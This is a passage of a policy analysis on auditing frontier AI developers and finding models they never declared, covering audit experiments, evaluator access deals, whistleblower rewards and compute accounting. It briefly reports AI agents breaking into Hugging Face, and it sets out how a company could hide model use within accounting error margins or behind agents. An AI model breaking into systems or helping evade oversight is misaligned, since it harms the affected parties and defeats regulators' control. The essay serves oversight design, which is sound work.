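Auditors also need time to read what they collect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had two days on site at first and six in total. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records with an AI agent and missed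 a set of them. Each audit report should therefore state which records a person read, which only software read and which nobody read.

### Whether the threat of an audit changes behaviour

No one has run an experiment on audits of AI developers. The closest evidence comes from studies of roads, factories and taxes, which compared how people behaved under different audit risks.

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports Benjamin Olken's study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Before construction, he had randomly chosen villages told that the central government's auditors would certainly examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what the villages claimed to have spent.

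In villages that did not expect an audit, about 28 per cent of the spending was missing. Telling officials that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This worked because officials knew about the audit before they decided how much to steal, which supports announcing an audit rate in advance. But most of the theft continued. The auditors mainly found breaches of procedure, which seldom prove theft, so officials could expect an audit without expecting punishment. Officials also gave more project jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors were less likely to question.

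More frequent inspections can achieve even less if they go to the wrong places. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers doubled the inspection rate for about half the plants and had the regulator assign the extra inspections at random. The extra inspections only slightly increased compliance with pollution limits.

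Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the regulator targeted itself. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The regulator's staff had information, such as a plant's history, that helped them judge where the worst pollution was likely to be. An AI regulator may also have useful information, such as a sudden jump in a developer's research output or an unexplained purchase of computing. It should use most of its visits to follow up on such signs but keep some random, because a company that hides a model well may give no sign.

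A Danish experiment suggests that independent information matters more than the threat of an audit. Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner, Pedersen and Saez (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011) studied about 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half. The following year it sent some taxpayers letters saying they had a 50 or 100 per cent chance of being audited, and sent others no letter.

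Taxpayers who had been audited reported more income the next year. The letters also made people more honest, especially the letters that threatened a certain audit. But the kind of income made the largest difference. People evaded tax on well under 1 per cent of income such as wages and interest, which employers and banks report directly to the Danish authorities, compared with around 40 per cent of income that only the taxpayer reported. The same people could be honest about their wages and dishonest about a second job, so honesty depended heavily on whether someone else had already reported the income.

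A company's list of internal models is currently like self-reported income, because nobody else reports it. The Danish results suggest that a regulator could deter concealment more effectively by getting reports from other organisations, such as cloud computing providers, than by writing to developers about the next audit.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that licensed private verifiers have a conflict of interest if developers select and pay them. A strict verifier may lose its client to a more lenient one. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose their own licensed verifier. Connecticut's new AI law lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help companies in court.

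The best evidence for the objection is another experiment in Gujarat, where certain plants must hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 of these plants for two years. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. The researchers also sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate reports.

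Auditors whom the plants chose reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. When auditors were assigned at random, paid independently and checked by repeat measurements, they were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

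Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that private organisations understand AI better than government agencies do, and that competition encourages them to improve their methods. But in Gujarat, competition rewarded auditors who told plant owners what they wanted to hear. Whether competition improves audits depends on who the customer is. If the regulator assigned the work, verifiers would have to compete for the regulator's approval.

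A second reply is that government can license the verifiers and inspect their work. The United States does this for financial auditors through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board's staff found that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so these rates are probably higher than the average for all audits, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, weak audits remain common more than twenty years after inspections began, so an AI regulator shouldn't assume that a licence guarantees good work.

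AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money, so it has good reason to examine them carefully. Insurers can usually also refuse a claim if the customer hid an important fact, which would give a developer another reason to declare its models. But insurance covers only harms for which somebody can claim compensation, and a hidden model that gave its owner a research lead might never lead to a claim. An insurer also cannot pay out more than its capital, so it may have little reason to care how far the losses from a catastrophe would exceed that amount.

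Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still hope for future work. They call for urgent research on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and would require another source of payment at AAL-3. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, where there are few clients.

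The Gujarat arrangement may be the easiest alternative to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund. The regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and have a second team repeat part of the work. Assignment could not be completely random at first, because few organisations are qualified and some of them would have conflicts of interest, but the regulator could still choose the auditor.

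### What became of the September promises

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this arrangement is attractive because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

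AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, no payment contingent on findings, and no other significant business with the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock et al., recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Its top three priorities are the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security, and whether models behave as intended, and they do not include checking that the company has declared every model.

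The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites unnamed people who said that on 5 October both developers were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The developers feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would have made it harder for other staff to talk to the evaluators.

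Anthropic reached an agreement with METR first. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

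Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The open letter's signatories wanted to exclude this kind of commercial tie.

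METR published the first results of its new access on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors progress faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing. A regulator bound by confidentiality could receive the full version, so that someone outside the company could check the conclusions without making the secrets public.

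OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
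| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | That run only; a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models; no public results on internal-only models |
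| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He also says that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

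Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has some useful protections. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only after establishing it independently or obtaining a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the refusal.

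The rules on talking to staff are a bigger obstacle to finding a hidden model. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A researcher who wanted to report an undeclared model would therefore have to reveal that intention to the people hiding it, or go to someone else. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but OpenAI would know whom they had asked for.

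Staff may also fear the consequences of talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak will be less willing to talk to evaluators.

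METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of noticing an undeclared model, because its members can search the company's systems without naming a model first and might find an unfamiliar name in a log or document. But six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up. Managers who wanted to hide a model would also know which systems the team could search.

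All these agreements are voluntary, so a company that intended to hide a model could end the access or never grant it. A law would deter such a company only if it guaranteed evaluators entry, private interviews with staff of their choice and a confidential way to report to the regulator.

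## Finding a model that was never declared

An auditor who works from a company's list of models needs evidence from another source to find a model that isn't on it. The company can leave the model out of every document it writes, but some people have to know about it and some chips have to run it. A regulator can therefore look for it through insiders or compute accounting.

### Who exposes corporate fraud, and how long it takes

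In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find who started the chain of discovery. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

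Of the frauds that a company's own board or managers did not reveal, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, outside auditors 10.5 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The figure for employees may be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off journalists in some of the cases credited to the media.

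The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Dyck and colleagues link this rise to a 2002 auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, though the scandals may also have made auditors more careful. An AI auditing standard could likewise make auditors responsible for looking for undeclared models. It would also need to protect them from losing business, because half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of those who had missed one.

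*Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial survey of its members, covers 2,402 cases they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. External audits exposed about 2 per cent. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent.

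The typical fraud lasted 12 months before discovery, three times as long as the hidden model in the 120-day example. A third of the frauds were discovered within six months. But frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months, and false financial statements 24 months. These frauds resemble hiding a model more closely, because senior people organise the deception and control the records.

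Both studies include only discovered frauds, and most frauds probably stay hidden. Most of the ACFE's cases, unlike a hidden model, involve employees stealing from their employer, so the managers who receive a tip usually want to act on it. Of the whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a hotline, 32 per cent told their direct supervisor. At a company hiding a model, that supervisor might be helping to hide it.

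Customers would not provide tips either, but suppliers such as cloud computing companies or data contractors might notice work that didn't match anything the developer had announced.

### Protection, channels and rewards

Employees who report their company can lose a lot. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

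Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the AI risks that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal. Retaliation is also difficult to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can easily tell which account is right.

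If developers had a legal duty to declare every model, hiding one would be a violation. California's general employment law already protects employees who report suspected violations to the government. SB 53 adds protections specific to AI, and a federal bill would add others.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in the Senate |
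| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI law and failures to respond to a danger |
| Whom they can tell | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people at the company with power to act | Congress, the Justice Department or their employer |
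| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Financial reward | None | None |

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

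SB 53's main weakness is that it covers so few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The engineer who allocates chips to projects is among the people most likely to notice a hidden model, but may have no formal responsibility for safety. An engineer without that responsibility would have to rely on the general employment law and persuade a court that leaving the model off the company's reports was illegal. Whether a court would agree is uncertain while no law requires a complete list of models.

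The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced that May, would cover the engineer. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups have endorsed the bill, and that the companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourages staff from making disclosures.

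The bill would protect an employee who reported a hidden model that was dangerous or easy to steal. It may not protect someone who reported only that the model was missing from a list, because federal law doesn't require the list. Congress could solve this by passing the bill together with a requirement that developers declare their models.

Protection may not be enough to persuade many people to report. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't do it again.

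Paying whistleblowers seems to work better. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. These rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, and the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other industry characteristics. Whistleblowers who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average. In a summary of their research, Dyck and colleagues recommend extending rewards to corporate fraud in general, and say that rewards in health care have not led to an excessive number of frivolous suits.

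The SEC has since introduced a similar scheme, paying 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The value of such a reward for reporting a hidden model would depend on the fine. In the earlier example, a company that the regulator had discovered paid the full fine one time in three. At the lowest rate of 10 per cent, an employee could then expect

- about $33,000 from a $1 million fine, if the scheme covered fines that small
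- $4 million from a $120 million fine
- $40 million from a $1.2 billion fine.

An employee with $2 million in shares at risk would lose heavily by reporting under the first fine, but not under the other two. California's $1 million maximum is therefore too small to finance a useful reward. A legislature that didn't want to raise the fine could pay rewards from a separate fund.

A reward tied to a daily fine could tempt employees to delay reporting. If the fine grew by $1 million a day and the reward were 10% of it, an employee would receive $3 million for a report on day 30 but $12 million for one on day 120. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. An AI regulator should go further and pay the most for early reports.

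### When few people know, or agents do the work

Fraud statistics are a poor guide to a model that only a handful of staff know about. Suppose that 60 people know about a hidden model and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within four months is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91%

If only six people know about the model, the exponent falls to 24 and the chance that at least one of them reports it falls to about 21 per cent. Managers would probably also choose the six for their loyalty. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting the model in a given month, the total chance of a report would be less than 5 per cent.

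The ACFE's figures give some reason to doubt that the number of people who know a secret matters this much. Frauds by three or more people lasted 12 months on average, the same as frauds by one person. But accomplices profit from a fraud and so have good reason to keep quiet, whereas a researcher who merely uses a hidden model may have little to gain from its secrecy.

A hidden model can reduce the number of people who know about it by doing some of their work. Suppose 60 of a company's 600 researchers would have known about the model, but software agents do the work of 54 of them, so only six know. An auditor who interviews 30 of the 600 at random then has a 27 per cent chance of meeting someone who knows, down from 96 per cent. If one in twenty of those who know would admit it, the chance of hearing about the model falls from 14 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. No statistics from past frauds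 cover a workforce that includes software agents.

Agents could in principle report misconduct themselves, but a regulator shouldn't count on this, since the company trains them, writes their instructions and controls whom they can contact. Their logs are more promising, because they usually record commands, messages and code changes in detail, whereas researchers can talk in person without leaving a record. A law that made companies keep these logs for several years, and let auditors search them without first naming a model, would provide some of the evidence that would otherwise come from human witnesses. The company would still hold the logs, so auditors would need to check them against other evidence.

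### Reconciling declared work with the chips

Compute accounting starts from physical evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explain how states could verify rules on large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced AI chips running for several months. A verifier would have to establish that:

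- the company did the training and other work that it declared (which the paper calls subgoal 1.A)
- this work met the rules, for example on safety tests (1.B)
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work (2.A)
- the company has no large group of undeclared chips (2.B).

If all four statements are true, the company can't have broken the rules on a large scale. A company that wants to cheat will violate whichever statement is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a violation of any of three statements but a 30 per cent chance for the fourth, a company that knows these odds will violate the fourth and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

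A company can hide a model by attributing its chip time to another project, leaving the time out of its accounts or running the model on chips that the regulator doesn't know about. Each method makes a different statement by the company false, so the regulator has to look for all three.

It begins with a list of the company's chips, including rented ones, and compares the list with records from chip makers, cloud providers and data centres. Suppose this confirms that the company has 100,000 identical chips. Over 30 days they could provide

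100,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 72 million chip-hours

The company then declares how it used them. Its account for the month might look like this.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training declared models | 41.00 |
| Serving customers | 17.00 |
| Declared internal use and experiments | 8.00 |
| Repairs and idle time | 4.56 |
| Unexplained | 1.44 |
| Total capacity | 72.00 |

An auditor has to check the first four rows as well as the fifth, because the company could have hidden the model's chip time in any of them. To test the training figure, the auditor asks for the code, the data and the copies of the model that the company saved during training. A separate group of trusted computers then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training, starting each from a saved copy. If each result is very close to the next saved copy, the run probably took place as declared.

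The auditor can test the other rows similarly, by repeating a sample of the requests that a declared model answered or by comparing power readings with the hours when chips were supposedly idle. Power readings alone are not enough to identify a hidden model. At a site where each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, a meter can show a total draw of 140 megawatts, but not whether 2.8 of those megawatts are powering a hidden model or a declared one.

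None of these measurements is exact. For instance, the auditor may not know whether the declared training ran at 38 or 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed. That difference alone changes the estimate of the computing the training needed by about 2 million chip-hours, which is more than the unexplained amount. Estimating how efficiently a given job should run is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

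If the auditor can account for the total only to within 2 per cent, the missing 1.44 million chip-hours might be measurement error. They might also be a group of chips that ran a hidden model all month:

1.44 million chip-hours ÷ 720 hours = 2,000 chips

The same percentage margin of error would let a larger company hide more chips. A company with a million chips could hide 20,000 of them within a 2 per cent margin. A regulator should therefore set the permitted error as a number of chips rather than a percentage, and demand more precise accounts from the largest developers.

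### Why running a model is harder to find than training one

A frontier model takes far more computing to train than to run for a modest number of users. To put rough numbers on this, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

Suppose also that one running copy of the finished model occupies 20 chips and can power 25 agents at once. The table shows what a company with 100,000 chips could do within different margins of error.

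| Margin of error | Chips within the margin | Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations | Agents the chips could run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.6 years | 6,250 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 4 years | 2,500 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 16 years | 625 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 79 years | 125 |

With a 2 per cent margin, the company couldn't secretly train such a model in time for it to be useful, but it could run 2,500 agents day and night. Even a 0.1 per cent margin would allow 125 agents. Faster chips would make the problem worse, because 2,000 chips that were each five times as fast could complete the training in about 290 days.

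Running a model is also less conspicuous than training one for reasons other than scale. Large training runs usually keep thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks or months, whereas a company can run copies of a finished model in several places and start or stop them as needed. Internal use also resembles serving customers, since demand for both rises and falls during the day. Baker and colleagues warn that power meters and similar sensors could miss small deployments, which may fall within their margins of error. They also consider whistleblowers and interviews, the other main way of finding a hidden model, unlikely to be reliable in such cases, because a small deployment needs few people.

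The best time to find a powerful model is usually before anyone uses it. In the 120-day example, the company had to train the model before day 1, and good accounts might have shown the training months earlier. A regulator should require companies to record whether the model from each large training run is in use, in storage or deleted. Otherwise, a company could declare the training honestly and later claim that it had abandoned the result.

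This wouldn't catch everything, because a company can greatly improve a declared model with additional training that uses much less computing than the original run. The company might then treat the improved version as the same model, so the specimen certificate asks for variants as well as original models.

Delays in the accounts also limit how much use the regulator can prevent. If a company closes its accounts every 30 days and auditors take another 15 to check them, a model that starts running on day 1 can first show up on day 45. The regulator could still prevent 75 of the 120 days of use. With quarterly accounts and the same checking time, the regulator would find out on about day 105, with only 15 days of use left.

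### What a regulator could use now

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues assessed how well the possible methods would work against a state determined to deceive foreign inspectors. They concluded that the methods based on staff could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that such a state could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. A government that oversees its own companies has an easier task, because it can demand records and punish people who falsify them.

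| Method | What is available | Main obstacle to finding a hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff and interviews | Usable now | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Job records, cloud invoices and electricity bills | Usable now, if the law gives access | The company controls many of the records |
| Power meters and other sensors on chips | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research | Small deployments fit within the margin of error |
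| Devices that read traffic between chips | Might work with existing chips; stronger versions need new hardware | Nobody has solved how to match the traffic reliably to a declared job |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common | Attackers could probably defeat the current versions |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Needs secure computers and access to code and data | Can confirm declared work, but can't reveal work on unknown chips |

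The second row describes ordinary auditing. Companies with large computing clusters use software to assign chips to jobs, and the software's records can show who started a job, when it ran and how many chips it used. Records from a cloud provider are harder for the developer to alter. Developers that own their data centres lack this independent check, so regulators may want to install tamper-resistant meters in those data centres first.

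Security features inside chips could eventually give the most precise accounts. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets an outsider run an agreed test on a company's model without seeing the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, such a test doesn't show that the company has provided every model.

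Undeclared chips are a separate problem because technical checks on known data centres can't reveal a cluster somewhere else. To find one, a regulator needs sales records, inspections and information from suppliers. If a developer rents chips abroad, a national regulator also depends on foreign governments. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud providers report violations by their customers. A provider that should have noticed a violation but failed to report it could then share the blame.

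### Why a model's answers don't identify it reliably

Researchers can try to identify a running model by sending it questions and comparing its answers with those of known models, because models' answers have recognisable patterns. But outsiders can't question a purely internal model unless the company gives them access, so they can't use this method to start the search. It could only help an auditor already inside the company check whether a system labelled as a declared model really was that model.

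Even then, the answers can be misleading. A model may respond differently after extra training or a change to its instructions, and two models may respond alike if one was trained on the other's answers. Most systems generate text partly at random, and small differences in how chips round numbers can change an answer even when the settings are the same. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest company might recognise a test and fake the response, and that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how a company trained a model.

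Occasional errors become a serious problem in a large search. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 systems uses an undeclared model, and a test recognises that model 90 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other systems. The test would produce about 50 false alarms, so a flagged system would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the one that uses the undeclared model.

An auditor can do much better with a copy of the declared model and a record of the system's work. The auditor repeats some of the recorded requests with the same settings and checks whether the results match, allowing for small differences that the hardware might cause. A digital fingerprint of the model's file is more exact, because changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint. It can confirm that two files are identical, but it can't distinguish a harmless adjustment from a completely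 new model.

All these comparisons require the company to show which file and records belong to the running system. Without secure chips or trusted monitoring devices, the company could show the auditor a declared model while using another for the work.

### Confidentiality, surveillance and false alarms

Better accounts require more sensitive information. To repeat a stretch of training, an auditor needs the code, the data and copies of the model, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. To repeat a customer's request, the auditor may need a private conversation about the customer's health or business. A regulator that collected all this would also give its officials power they could abuse.

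Baker and colleagues recommend using a secure computer that can take in a large amount of information but output only a small result, such as whether the model passed the test. The company and the regulator would both inspect the computer beforehand. This is better than sending copies to a government office, but the small output can hinder an investigation. If the result is "failed", an auditor can't tell an undeclared model from a mistake in the records without asking to see more.

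Basic information about chips is less sensitive than code or conversations. A competitor could learn something from the size and location of a developer's data centres, but it couldn't use them to copy a model. Regulators could therefore collect lists of chips and total chip-hours routinely, and ask for code or conversations only when the totals don't add up. Limiting these reports to large clusters would also keep inspectors away from universities, small companies and people's own computers, though it would leave small deployments of powerful models unexamined.

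Monitoring staff has different drawbacks. Reading everyone's messages is much more intrusive than interviews and protected reports, and employees who feel constantly watched may be less willing to speak to outsiders. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors might one day make interviews more informative, but that governments could abuse them. A domestic regulator that offers rewards and confidential interviews has little need for such methods.

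False alarms also burden honest companies. A broken meter or a badly labelled experiment could produce the same 1.44 million unexplained chip-hours as a hidden model. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary pause of the computers or a partial penalty. Here, the regulator could first ask which jobs ran on the affected chips and question the engineers who assigned them. If the company had deleted the records or refused to let its engineers talk, the regulator would have much better grounds for ordering a pause.
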